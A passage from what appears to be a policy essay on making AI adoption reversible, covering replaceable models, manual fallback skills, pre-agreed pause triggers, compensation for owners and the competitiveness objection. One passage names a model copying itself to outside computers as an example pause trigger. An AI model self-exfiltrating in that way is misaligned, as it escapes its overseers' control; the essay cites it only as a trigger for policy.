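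Replaceable design has a similar limit. Tewari measures how replaceable a system's model is with ρ (rho), the share of any improvement in newer models that a firm can get without paying for a new installation. If the current model has a quality of 100 and a new one has 150, a system with a ρ of 0.2 improves only to 110, while one with a ρ of 0.9 improves to 145. A firm can raise ρ by keeping its data separate from the model and having its own tests for replacements. The same design should make it easier to go back to an older, safer model. But if the government withdraws all the models, the firm can replace them only with ordinary software or people.

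People can take over a paused AI system's work only if they still know how to do it. In May 2021 Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock files and demand payment. Staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept emergency care going, and full recovery took about four months. Ireland had no national electronic health record at the time, and many hospitals still did much of their work on paper. This probably made the return to paper easier, so a more computerised health service might have coped less well.

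Employers could help staff keep their skills by having them regularly do some of their work without AI. The US Naval Academy took a similar precaution in 2015, when it went back to teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. The mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* suggests that doing a fifth of tasks without AI would preserve a lot of skill, but nobody has tested that share in a real workplace.

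Firms may not pay for enough practice voluntarily. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example spends 8 a year to keep its clerks in practice. In a two-year withdrawal, this would save the 20 a year it would otherwise lose because its fallback had decayed, and perhaps another 60 in the chaotic first weeks, for a total of 100. The practice therefore pays for itself if the chance of such a withdrawal is above 8% a year. If policyholders would also save 100 because their claims were paid on time, the practice is worthwhile for society above 4%. Between 4% and 8%, the insurer won't pay for it unless a regulator requires it.

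The calculation leaves out ordinary outages, when the same clerks would be useful. In June 2025, for example, ChatGPT failed for many users for more than ten hours. Practice is therefore one of the few measures that can repay its cost even if no government orders a pause.

### Deciding in advance

A government can also decide in advance what would trigger a pause, how quickly it would take effect and who would be exempt. The trigger is a measurable event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. It imposes little burden until someone has to act on it, and it is easier to agree on while nobody knows whose product will set it off.

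The difficulty is getting people to keep a commitment to pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It weakened that promise in February 2026, arguing that its pause would help little if less careful rivals continued. A company can change its own conditions for pausing whenever it likes. A law is harder to change, but legislators can still do so if they want to keep the benefits of AI.

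Rules that bind several companies would remove part of the excuse for not pausing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass, and companies are most likely to disagree on those points.

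A withdrawal announced six years ahead would let most owners use their chips until they wear out, as the Montreal Protocol did with refrigerators, but when a pause is triggered, the danger is usually urgent. One compromise would be to ban new uses immediately and then withdraw existing ones, starting with the most dangerous and giving the most time to low-risk users who need it.

An exemption can decide whether a pause becomes law. Data Center Watch reports that Maine's legislature approved an 18-month halt on data centres above 20 megawatts in 2026, but the governor vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. With that exemption, the rest of the moratorium might have become law.

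Hospitals and emergency services are the obvious candidates for exemption from a pause on AI already in use. However, a hospital that expects a permanent exemption has no reason to keep its manual procedures, so it becomes more dependent on AI each year. Exemptions would avoid this if they expired and a hospital could renew them only after testing its manual procedures.

### Compensation

If the government compensates owners for what they lose in a pause, they have less reason to fight it. But owners who expect compensation will invest too much. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed this in 1984 for land that the government might take for public use, and the reasoning also applies to AI.

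Suppose a firm is thinking of spending 100 on software and training. It will get back 130 if AI stays legal and nothing if the government bans it. The firm puts the chance of a ban at 40%, which makes the average return 78, so it doesn't invest, and society avoids a likely waste.

If the government promises to refund the full 100 after a ban, the firm's average return rises to 78 + 40 = 118, so it invests and expects to gain 18. Taxpayers expect to pay 40, so together they and the firm are on average 22 worse off than if the firm had not invested. The ban also becomes harder to carry out, because the government would have to pay every such firm 100 when it imposes the ban.

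A fixed payment avoids the problem. If every firm gets 40 after a ban whether it invested or not, investing still leaves a firm 22 worse off on average, so it doesn't invest. A government could also announce a date after which new investments earn no refund. Germany did roughly the opposite with nuclear power. It extended its reactors' lives in 2010 and then abandoned the extension, and in 2016 its constitutional court ruled that the operators deserved compensation for some of what they had spent while the extension lasted.

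Germany used auctions to give owners of hard-coal plants a reason to close early. From 2020 they could bid for payments to close, and the government accepted the lowest bids, adjusted for emissions. The maximum payment fell in later rounds, and the government could eventually order the remaining plants to close without paying. The first round closed about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million, including a large plant in Hamburg that had opened only in 2015. A similar auction could work for data centres, but it could hardly work for a firm that had reorganised its offices around AI, because it would be hard to verify what the firm had given up.

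Not compensating owners for a pause also has drawbacks. Owners would lobby harder against it, and a government that doesn't have to pay may order a pause without considering the damage. Any compensation the government promises has to be funded from the start. American carriers left Huawei equipment in place for years partly because Congress had not provided enough money to replace it.

### The case for letting AI become hard to remove

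Keeping AI easy to remove means giving up some of what it could do. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) wants governments to make AI adoption more reversible, as insurance against unwelcome effects. But he warns that a pause would delay benefits such as better cancer detection and tutoring.

Staying flexible costs the insurer 10 a year, because it gains 30 a year if it buys only licences and rebuilds nothing, instead of a net 40. In return, if the risk turns out to be 7%, it can stop and lose nothing, while an insurer that had rebuilt would lose 30 a year. If the risk is otherwise negligible, and any harm before the insurer finds out is ignored, flexibility is worthwhile only if there is more than a 25% chance that the risk is 7%.

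If rebuilding instead raised the net gain to 80 a year, the insurer would come out ahead even at a risk of 7%, and should rebuild regardless of what it expects to learn. The objection is therefore strongest where reorganising around AI brings large gains and the plausible risks are modest. Keeping clerks in practice is a cheaper compromise, at 8 a year, but it lowers the break-even risk only from 12% to 10%.

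The other objection is that careful companies and countries will lose to less careful ones. Amodei calls for a slowdown in the essay series *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he also warns there that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian governments. Sacks fears that too much regulation could make America "lose the AI race", according to *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026).

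This objection applies to some measures much more than to others. A developer that waits 90 days before using its best model for research gives its rivals 90 days to catch up, unless they have to wait too. A data-centre moratorium could slow all of a country's developers. But requiring banks to be able to process payments without AI puts the same burden on every bank in the country and does almost nothing to slow the next model. Foreign banks might have slightly lower costs, but they would have more trouble the next time their AI failed.
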